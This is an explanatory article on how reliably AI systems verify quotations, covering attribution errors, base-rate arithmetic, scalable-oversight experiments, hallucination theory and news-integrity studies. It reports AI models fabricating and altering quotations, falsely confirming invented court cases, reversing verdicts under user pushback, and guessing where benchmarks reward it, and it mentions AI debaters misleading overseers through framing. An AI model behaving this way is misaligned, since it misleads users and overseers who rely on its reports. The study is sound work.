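# How reliable is AI verification of who said what

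## What it means to check who said what

Verifying a quotation means finding out whether a person said or wrote the words credited to them, and where those words come from. Librarians, historians, journalists and fact-checkers have long done this by hand. The Congressional Research Service at the Library of Congress spent about three-quarters of a century checking quotations that members of Congress wanted to use in debate. It came to receive thousands of these questions a year, according to *Respectfully Quoted*, American Heritage's review of the dictionary that grew out of the service's files. The staff sorted the non-routine requests into "the hard ones, the repetitive ones, and the impossible ones."

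Anyone can now ask a language model to check who said what. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many assistants also use retrieval, meaning that they fetch documents from the web or a database and use them in their answers. They sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false content as fact, which can include false quotations.

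### Five claims in one sentence

An attribution is the claim that a particular person or document is the source of a statement. In its usual form, "X said Y," it bundles together five claims. A verifier (the person, program or model that checks the attribution and returns a verdict) has to settle each of them:

1. Existence: some record holds these words, or words recognisably like them.
2. Speaker: this person produced them.
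3. Occasion: the person did so at the time and place given.
4. Wording: what stands between the quotation marks is what the person said.
5. Meaning: in their original context, the words mean what the quotation makes them seem to mean.

"Houston, we have a problem" is a convenient example because the exchange was taped. People usually attribute the line to Jim Lovell, who commanded the Apollo 13 moon mission in April 1970. *Day 3, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015), a corrected transcript of the flight's radio traffic, gives the exchange second by second. Jack Swigert, another of the three astronauts, first reported "we've had a problem here." Mission Control asked for a repeat. Fifteen seconds after Swigert spoke, Lovell said "Houston, we've had a problem" and reported low voltage on one of the spacecraft's main electrical circuits.

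The line is therefore real, and it was said on the occasion people remember. The correct speaker depends on which sentence is meant, since Swigert made the first report and Lovell said the sentence that became famous. The usual wording gets the tense wrong. The 1995 film made that version popular, and Woods and colleagues note that its writers knew the real line and used the one audiences expected. The meaning has also changed a little. People now quote the line as cool understatement in the face of disaster, but in those first minutes the crew and the controllers suspected that faulty sensors had set off a false alarm.

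Other written records of the same few seconds differ. In NASA's booklet *Apollo 13: "Houston, we've got a problem"* (1970), Swigert's words appear as "Hey, we've got a problem here." The transcript site Spacelog attributes the opening "Okay, Houston" to the third astronaut, Fred Haise, and has Swigert say "I believe we've had a problem here." A verifier that checked only the NASA booklet would have confirmed a sentence that is not in the corrected transcript. Provenance, the chain from the statement a reader sees back to its first recorded occurrence, therefore matters even for an official source like the booklet, which is one link away from the tape.

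### How quotations go wrong

A fabricated quotation is one that nobody is recorded as having said. Many are attributed to Thomas Jefferson, including the remark that the things we surround ourselves with become "the museum of our soul and the archive of our experiences." In *Museum of our soul (Spurious Quotation)*, Berkes (2007) looked for the remark on behalf of Monticello, Jefferson's estate, and found no printed source earlier than a 2004 book, published 178 years after Jefferson died.

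An altered quotation changes the wording of a real original. Britain's Royal Mint put "Good books are warehouses of ideas" on the edge of a two-pound coin honouring H.G. Wells. Wells actually wrote "Good books are the warehouses of ideals," as Schaub reported for Kirkus Reviews. Dropping "the" is harmless, but replacing "ideals" with "ideas" changes the meaning. The coin also has a problem with context, since the sentence belongs to one of Wells's characters, and a Wells scholar told the press that this character's opinions are not always to be trusted.

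Misattribution credits real words to the wrong person or document. "Politics is the art of the possible" is sometimes attributed to Mr. Dooley, a fictional bartender of American newspaper humour, but Library of Congress researchers attributed it to Otto von Bismarck. Fact-checkers use the word more loosely. Snopes applies its "Misattributed" rating whenever the named person did not speak or write the material, which includes fabricated quotations. A quotation can also have both the wrong author and the wrong words. Jefferson is credited with "eternal vigilance is the price of liberty," but the closest match the researchers could find was a longer sentence from a speech that John Philpot Curran gave in Dublin in 1790.

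An out-of-context quotation is a difficult case because it gives a false impression even though every word in it is accurate. In 2024 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed Donald Trump telling supporters on 6 January 2021, "We're going to walk down to the Capitol", followed immediately by "And we fight. We fight like hell." BBC News reported in *BBC apologises to Trump over Panorama edit but refuses to pay compensation* (2025) that the two passages came more than 50 minutes apart, and that the first continued with a line about cheering on members of Congress. The BBC conceded that its edit gave "the mistaken impression" of a direct call for violence.

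The argument over meaning continued after that concession. Trump sued, and on 1 December 2026 the BBC told the court that any implications of the clip "are true or substantially true" (Klasfeld, 2026, *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump's Jan. 6 speech 'accurate'*). The BBC now argues that the speech did help incite the attack on the Capitol. Comparing the clip with the full speech takes a few minutes and shows exactly what the editors cut, but the two sides have disagreed for a year about whether the result misrepresents Trump, even though both have the same footage.

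### Confirmed, contradicted, not found

One authentic recording, letter or manuscript can confirm a quotation, but no amount of searching can show that the person never said it. People say a lot that nobody writes down, and much of what they write is lost or sits in archives that search engines don't cover.

Jefferson's papers are about as well kept as such records get. When the newspaper Inlander (2015) asked Anna Berkes, the Monticello librarian, how historians prove a Jefferson quotation false, Berkes began with a search of the papers. At that time, over 17,000 of roughly 19,000 documents were searchable. A search would miss the rest, along with anything Jefferson said only in conversation.

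Careful researchers word their findings accordingly. The entry on the "museum of our soul" lists the three collections Berkes searched and the phrases used, gives the date of a second check in 2019, and concludes, "To date, we have not found this statement in Thomas Jefferson's writings." Similarly, according to Big Think, Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, has very often written that there is "no substantive evidence that Einstein wrote or spoke this statement."

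A fact-checker can easily go from not finding a quotation to calling it false. Murphy (2019), in *Did Thomas Jefferson Say, 'Information Is The Currency Of Democracy'?*, checked a Facebook post and gave the verdict "False" because the expression appears nowhere in Jefferson's writings. Murphy cited a Monticello page with a more cautious finding, that there is "no evidence to confirm" that Jefferson said or wrote it. The stronger verdict is very probably right in this case, but a verifier that handles thousands of quotations will reject many genuine ones if it labels every quotation it cannot find as false.

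A verifier needs three verdicts. "Confirmed" means it has found a primary source in which this person says these words. "Contradicted" means it has found positive evidence against the attribution. "Not found" means it has searched, can list where it looked, and has found neither. "Not found" is a form of abstention, meaning the verifier cannot tell, but it also provides a useful record of the search.

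An attribution is easiest to disprove when it names an occasion and a complete record of that occasion survives. Merrill Perlman, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, points out that anyone can disprove "Play it again, Sam" by watching all of *Casablanca*, where nobody says it. "Churchill once said" names no occasion, so there is no comparable record to search. The joke about prepositions "up with which I will not put" circulates under Churchill's name in several wordings, which is a bad sign, and some versions place it in the House of Commons while others have it scribbled on a manuscript. No one has established where it came from, and Perlman calls it a mystery unlikely to be solved and advises writers to leave it alone.

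Confirmation also depends on the parties accepting that the record is genuine. In March 2026 Trump told reporters that the BBC clip was "AI-generated." Mollman (2026), in *Trump denies January 6 remarks in BBC lawsuit*, reports that in December his lawyers declined to admit that it was not. They also denied that he had repeatedly mentioned Vice President Mike Pence in the speech, although both of the remarks the BBC cited are in public recordings and in footage that a congressional committee broadcast in 2022. The many independent recordings make the denial easy to assess. With a single audio file of unknown origin, a verifier would have to establish where the recording came from before using it as evidence.

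### Precision, recall and the base rate

A verifier flags the attributions it judges to be false and passes the rest. Its recall is the share of all false attributions that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. The base rate is the share of the attributions it checks that are false, which depends on the material, not the verifier.

In this example, a verifier checks 10,000 quotations, 3% of which are false, as might be the case in a fairly careful publication. It catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The right-hand column shows results for the same verifier on a collection in which half the quotations are false, such as a batch of memes.

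| | 3% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|
| False quotations | 300 | 5,000 |
| True quotations | 9,700 | 5,000 |
| False quotations flagged | 270 | 4,500 |
| True quotations flagged | 485 | 250 |
| All flags | 755 | 4,750 |
| Precision (flags that are right) | 36% | 95% |
| Quotations passed | 9,245 | 5,250 |
| False quotations among those passed | 30 (0.3%) | 500 (9.5%) |

The same verifier, with 90% recall, is used in both columns. At the careful publication, nearly two in three flags are false alarms, because 5% of the many true quotations is more than 90% of the few false ones. But a pass there is reliable, since only 0.3% of the passed quotations are false. Among the memes, almost all the flags are right, but a pass is much less reliable, since nearly 10% of the passed quotations are false.

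With base rate *b* of false quotations, recall *r* and a share *f* of true quotations wrongly flagged, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For this verifier, precision is below one half when fewer than about 5.3% of the quotations are false. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the verifier is right on 94.9% of the careful publication's quotations, while a program that passed every quotation would be right on 97%.

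The same arithmetic shows that a verifier that treats "not found" as "false" can reject many genuine quotations. Suppose a search finds nine in ten genuine quotations, roughly the share of Jefferson's documents that were searchable in 2015, and never finds a false one. Out of the first 10,000 quotations, it will miss all 300 false ones and 970 genuine ones, so a quotation it cannot find is still genuine about three times in four. In the half-false collection, a quotation the same search cannot find has only a 9% chance of being genuine. How strongly a failed search suggests that a quotation is false depends on how much of the record the search covers and how common false quotations were to begin with.

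### Scalable oversight and the need for an answer key

So far, a patient person could redo any of these checks. AI safety researchers worry about the point at which people no longer can. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) combines both ideas in the question of whether an overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system without being able to reproduce its reasoning.

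If nobody can tell whether an AI's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. To get around this problem, Bowman and colleagues adopted a method that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, called "sandwiching." The experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, which they have no particular reason to trust, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts mark the results at the end. The non-experts represent humanity facing a stronger system, when there will be no experts who can check the answers.

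The team's own trial was a simplified version that used existing test answers in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, which is weak by present standards. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story instead of the usual 15 to 30. On the exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people using the model got 75%. On the stories, they got 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts, or for readers without a time limit, are 90% or higher.

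These results are encouraging, but the experiment had some problems. The experimenters showed participants the correct answer after every question, which won't be possible for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. They also excluded two of the ten participants for doing too well without help. Access to the model raised participants' confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their actual accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

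Participants working on the stories could not read a whole story in five minutes, but they could check a quotation from it. They learned to ask the model for a passage containing the answer and then look for that passage in the text. One of them called this the most reliable strategy.

Quotation checking makes a useful test case mainly because the source can be hard to find but the quotation is easy to check against it. Finding the source may mean searching millions of pages, which a model does far better than a person, but comparing two sentences then takes seconds. The answer also comes from the source rather than from the judges' opinions. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher gave similar reasons for the team's choice of fact-checking for its own oversight work: the task is already hard for people, and its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than judgments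 of preference or quality.

Those same features make checking quotations an easy case. Much of the work people want to give advanced AI has no recording to check against. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, observes that the evidence for supervising a model's intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that can be checked immediately, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly finds it unclear whether the leading oversight proposals work at all on "fuzzy" research tasks, which are those that are hard to supervise. If an oversight method fails on quotations, anyone who hopes to use it on research should worry. Success on quotations is much weaker evidence about how the method would do on research, because an overseer checking a quotation can understand the proof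 once somebody has found it.

The five claims are not equally easy to check, however. A document can often settle existence, speaker, occasion and wording. It frequently can't settle meaning, and there quotation checking starts to resemble the harder problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation that the AI chose strategically, because true evidence can mislead through its framing. The *Panorama* clip misled viewers in much the same way, whatever its editors intended, and a verifier that matched each phrase to the recording would have found no errors.

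## How AI systems produce false quotations and attributions

People may misquote one another because they misremember or intend to deceive. A language model can do so without either, because the way it produces text allows it to compose a sentence that nobody said, put it in quotation marks and attribute it to a real person.

### Quotation marks without copying

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. The model then repeats the calculation with that token added.

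A language model produces a quotation the same way it produces other text, by predicting likely next tokens, and this process does not include looking up what the person said. After "the minister said," an opening quotation mark is very likely because news stories so often have one there. The most likely next words are then ones that sound like a minister talking, and the closing mark follows when the sentence sounds finished.

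Models sometimes copy a famous passage exactly, because it appears thousands of times in the training text and its exact words are therefore the most probable ones. But a model tends to produce the most common version of a line, which may not be the original. For example, the film's wording, "Houston, we have a problem," is more familiar than Lovell's. A model can also copy from a document that retrieval has supplied. In both cases it reproduces the original only because those words are probable, and a near-synonym may be almost as probable. To guarantee an exact match, developers have to add software that copies the passage directly from the source into the answer.

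A BBC test from May 2025 shows what can happen without such software. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes," Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union, as saying that "members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000." In the BBC article it cited, Graham said that "members can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000." The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

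The model kept the sum of money and the order of the ideas, but it changed "can't afford" to "cannot withstand," "savage" to "drastic" and "cuts" to "reductions." This would be tolerable as a paraphrase, but the model made it a false quotation by adding one token, a quotation mark, at each end.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how such errors arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked whether a model would still produce falsehoods if its training text contained none.

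They compare writing with the apparently easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model can serve as the sorter. If there are *E* possible errors, count a statement as valid whenever the model's probability of writing it is above 1/*E*. Then

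*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of the model's output that is false, *m* is the share of test items it sorts wrongly, and *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps this difference small. If the other terms are also small, a model that sorts 10% of the test items wrongly will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

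The factor of two comes from how the test is built. A false statement that the sorter wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/*E* of appearing in the model's output, but it makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, because all the errors together make up half the test. Wrongly rejected truths lead to the same factor because they also appear in the test at half their natural frequency. When *δ* is small, the model must give statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that probability, and falsehoods make up the rest.

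True statements can't be sorted from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Knowing a million birthdays does not help anyone work out the next one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a simple rule for facts of this kind: after pretraining, the rate of falsehoods should be at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule rests on an older statistical estimate, explained in the supplement to the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item is one the sample missed.

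Quotations fit this description rather well. Most public remarks survive in only one or a few documents, and the plausible wrong wordings of a sentence vastly outnumber the right one, so *V*/*E* is tiny. Unlike birthdays, though, quotations can follow patterns that a model can learn, such as a politician's verbal habits. Learning these habits makes an invented remark sound more like its supposed speaker, but hardly more likely to be real.

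None of this makes false quotations inevitable. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are unavoidable. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame tests for how often models answer when they don't know. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The team reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

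OpenAI's example compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The bottom row of the table adds each model's calculated score if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

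By the usual measure o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty it is much worse, and a program that never answered anything would beat both models with a score of zero. (Nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if somebody had.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions of the main tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* would gain an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of one half gives the one-point penalty in the table, and a threshold of 90% gives a nine-point penalty.

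*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's response to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, objects that the paper's idea is not new and that three years of work since ChatGPT's release had only moderately reduced errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that the idea is not new. They see their contribution as the claim that extra tests for hallucination will achieve little while the tests that dominate the leaderboards reward guessing. That seems plausible, but they argue from incentives. They did not train one model under scoring that rewards guessing and another under scoring that does not, then compare how often the two made things up.

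The argument also fits some false quotations better than others. If a user asks what Graham said about pay and the model has no record of it, "I don't know" is the right answer, but the scoring discourages it. In the Birmingham case, the model had the information it needed, because its answer cited an article that contained the quotation. It paraphrased the quotation when it should have copied it, and a penalty for wrong answers would discourage this only if the graders compared the wording.

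Searching the web reduces hallucination but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find an answer. Assistants that search now decline to answer less often than they used to. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. The study also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots failed to respond to 31% of questions in August 2024 and to none a year later.

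The rates in the table describe models from 2025, and newer figures need careful reading. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. In results from spring 2026 reported by the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and left 6% unanswered. The website wrongly concludes that the model produced about one and a half false answers for every correct one. On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro a rate of 50%. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones, and the test does not examine quotations.

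### How often assistants misquote the news

The EBU and BBC study examined quotations. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and some added their own. Every prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

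The 271 journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion they could choose "no issues," "some issues," "significant issues" or "don't know." A significant issue was one that could materially mislead a reader, and 45% of the 2,709 answers to the core questions had at least one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy with 20%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants.

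Quotations had a question of their own, which asked whether the direct quotes in an answer accurately reflected the source cited for them. It applied to the 1,053 core answers that contained any. The report gives the raw counts in an appendix, and these percentages come from them:

| | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
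| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 2% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% | 5% |

The report's headline figure for quotations is 12%. Including minor issues, which matter to anyone who expects a quotation to be word for word, brings the total to 40%.

These figures are shares of answers, so an answer with three invented quotations counts once, as does one with one bad quotation among five good ones. The share of individual quotations that were false could therefore be much lower than 40%. The quality control, however, was mostly a check against overstatement. Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had reported, which would remove false alarms but not find errors the journalist had missed.

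The appendix also shows that a citation does not guarantee an accurate quotation. In 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, the assistant cited the evaluating broadcaster's own news content for the faulty quotation. Journalists were best placed to check these quotations against the original articles.

The broadcasters have an interest in the results. They were judging how other companies use their journalism, and according to the EBU (2025), they are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. The journalists were not told which assistant wrote each answer, which kept them from favouring one company over another, but they knew they were marking AI. Still, the published examples set the answer's words beside the source's, and the discrepancies are clear.

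The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which the EBU and BBC published alongside the study, sorts quotation failures into four kinds. The EBU's toolkit (2025) gives these examples, among others:

- Fabricated quotes: Gemini wrote that Hungary's Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, a phrase that does not appear in the source it cited.
- Altered quotes: ChatGPT had Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, call US tariffs a "stupid trade war." He had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do."
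- Inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution: ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair." The words were those of Yulia Svyrydenko, Ukraine's economy minister at the time, and the cited source had her name right.
- Inappropriate signposting: Perplexity used a source's exact words without quotation marks, so that readers could not tell quotation from paraphrase.

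The mistake in the Trudeau example probably came from news reports, according to Radio-Canada's evaluator, who noted that several outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. The speaker category also covers descriptions that mislead without naming the wrong person. For example, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. None of the four categories is specifically for accurate words taken out of context, and the toolkit deals with missing context separately.

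It is harder to tell whether assistants have improved since mid-2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers containing a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its two rounds, even though the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026), which covered an EBU event, still cited the October figures.

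*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. This result is encouraging, but we can't learn much about quotations from it, because a chatbot can reject a false story about who bombed a monastery without reproducing anyone's words exactly.

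### How false quotations reached print

A false quotation in a chatbot's answer misleads one reader. When a journalist copies it into a newspaper article, readers are more likely to believe it, and later writers may cite the article as a source.

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times printed an article by Matina Stevis-Gridneff, its Canada bureau chief. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats." According to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article said he made the remark in a speech in March. The quotation stayed online until 1 May, when the newspaper replaced it with quotations from a speech he gave in April.

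Willison (2026) reproduced the editors' explanation of the Poilievre quotation: the tool had returned a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation." This is the same error as in the Birmingham case, with higher stakes. The summary may even have been a fair account of what Poilievre thought, which would have made the quotation easier to believe. But saying that a politician disapproves of defectors is a much weaker claim than saying he called them turncoats, and people remember and repeat the stronger claim.

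The editors faulted the reporter for not verifying the tool's output. The remark was attributed to a named speaker on a particular occasion, so checking it meant finding the speech and looking for the word. Once somebody had the transcript, a text comparison would have exposed the problem in seconds. The editors said the Times had "learned" of the error, but it is unclear who spotted it. Michelle Cyca, of the Canadian magazine The Walrus, pointed out that the newspaper had not specified the tool. Without the prompt and the full answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporter asked for quotations or asked for a summary and got one containing quotation marks.

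The editors rightly limited their denial to the April speech, writing that Poilievre had not called the politicians turncoats "in that speech." The record of one speech can't show whether he called them that elsewhere.

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained AI-generated quotations that the named source had never said. According to Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the site already banned AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and used for demonstration, and had for years covered the risks of relying on AI tools. The editors reviewed recent work, found no further problems and called it an isolated incident. A ban does not help editors recognise invented quotations in a finished draft, because they look like real ones.

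Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects our sense of reality, had 26 quotations that failed scrutiny. Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, started asking about them five days after the book was published in May 2026, beginning with one from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum gives an unusual explanation for some of them: AI "fixed" quotations already in the text during editing, which took five rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

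This explanation comes from Rosenbaum himself, who has a reputation to repair, but it is consistent with how models edit text. A model asked to polish a paragraph will often rewrite all of it, including the quotations. Unless the software protects quoted text, the model can correct a speaker's grammar as readily as the author's. An AI tool that rewrites a page after fact-checking can therefore alter quotations that were already approved.

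Rosenbaum also says that the editors caught the web addresses that led nowhere, the false document identifiers and the quotations with no source, but missed some false quotations that read smoothly. Any check that relies on something looking wrong will leave the most convincing false quotations in place.

These three cases cannot show how common the problem is, because they are only the ones somebody noticed. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mishaps in the trade publication Press Gazette, is also limited to known cases. A false quotation is more likely to be noticed when its supposed speaker is alive, prominent and would probably read the article.

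### Invented references

Models invent documents for much the same reason that they invent remarks. A model easily learns the rigid form of a reference, with its author, title, year and perhaps a journal or court, but the particular combination of details may occur only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They got three different titles, each with a year, and every title and year was wrong. Search does not always prevent this. The EBU's toolkit includes an answer in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040." There is no such article, and the EU has no official policy of that name.

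An invented reference should be easier to expose than an invented remark, because a reader can look it up. A court decision that is missing from the cited volume of law reports is suspect, whereas a remark that can't be found might have gone unrecorded. Lawyers have still filed invented references. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up, including quotations from the judges. One of the lawyers had tried to verify a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and had received a false confirmation.

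## Naming the speaker from memory or from a given text

Like the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, people often check a quotation by asking a chatbot. They paste in a sentence and ask who said it. Unless the chatbot searches the web, it answers from memory, meaning the statistical traces its training text left in it.

Researchers use the term "quotation attribution" for two different tasks. In the open task, the model is given only the quotation, and the author could be anyone. In the closed task, the model is also given a text, such as a novel or a news story, and works out which person in it is speaking. The best systems score above 90% on the closed task, while no model reached 30% on a large test of the open task in 2026. A claim that a model is good at "quote attribution" therefore means little unless we know which task its developers tested.

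### Asking a model what it remembers

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, ran an early trial of ChatGPT as a quotation checker in *ChatGPT Experiments*, asking questions in the form "Did Joe Biden say...?" ChatGPT confirmed short, widely repeated lines such as "I still believe it's a gateway drug," but rejected that line when the tester added "just like cocaine." When the tester attributed Donald Trump's promise to build a border wall to Biden, ChatGPT correctly named Trump.

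ChatGPT did worse on the quotations that somebody might need to check. Two were long, genuine and little known, one about racial preferences and the other about Franklin Roosevelt's plan to pack the Supreme Court. A web search easily found both, but ChatGPT said it "couldn't find any evidence" for one and denied the other outright. The tester insisted that the quotation about the court plan was real. ChatGPT apologised, and when the tester repeated the original question, it answered yes.

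GDELT tried only a handful of prompts on a model that is now very old, but the failures are worth remembering. "Couldn't find any evidence" sounds like the result of a search, but ChatGPT had not searched anything and had only failed to recognise the words. The tester also reversed the verdict without offering any evidence, so a user who was wrong could presumably have done so just as easily, although GDELT did not try that.

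Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the open task on a much larger scale to see whether models recognise some groups of authors better than others. Models do better with famous authors, and White male authors were the most famous group in the 500,000 quotations the researchers started from. To separate the effect of group from that of fame, they built a test, AttriBench, in which the groups are equally famous.

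They measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, on a logarithmic scale. For each author in the smallest group, they looked for one author in every other group with a similar number of results. They drew the same number of quotations from each of the matched authors, up to ten each. One set has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Black, White, Asian and Latino authors. In the first set, the average author's name gets roughly 107,000 results, and the group averages are almost identical.

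The team put these quotations to 11 models. The direct prompt was "Please identify the author of the following quote." The strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, got about 25% to 27% right on the first set and 21% to 23% on the second. Five well-known models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 10% on both.

The models usually named someone even when they couldn't identify the speaker. GPT-5.1 named the right person for 26.7% of the quotations in the first set, the wrong person for roughly 60%, and no one for about 13%. When it did give a name, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Most tests reward this kind of guessing, which makes the open task a poor way to check attributions.

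The models were most accurate on White authors. In the first set, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate on White men than on any other group. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Latino or Asian authors. To check whether White men's quotations appear online with their authors' names more often, Berman and colleagues searched for 3,188 of the quotations together with the names. They found similar numbers of results for all four groups. Guessing, which AttriBench does not distinguish from memory, might explain part of the gap. A model that names a White man whenever it doesn't recognise a line will sometimes be right about a White man and never about anyone else.

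### Leaving the author out

A second prompt asked for something vaguer: "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written." GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, mostly because it often named nobody. Berman and colleagues call this suppression and measure it in two ways:

- Omission suppression is the probability that a model names no author at all when it gets the context prompt and nothing else.
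- Evidence-conditioned suppression is the probability that a model fails to name the correct author when it gets the context prompt along with five quotations and their authors, one of which is the quotation in question with its correct author.

The second measure also counts answers that name the wrong person. This table gives both measures for the first set of quotations, with a simple average over the 11 models.

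| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author named: GPT-5.1 | 47% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| No author named: Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54% | 66% | 67% | 69% |
| No author named: all 11 models | 47% | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| Supplied author not named: GPT-5.1 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
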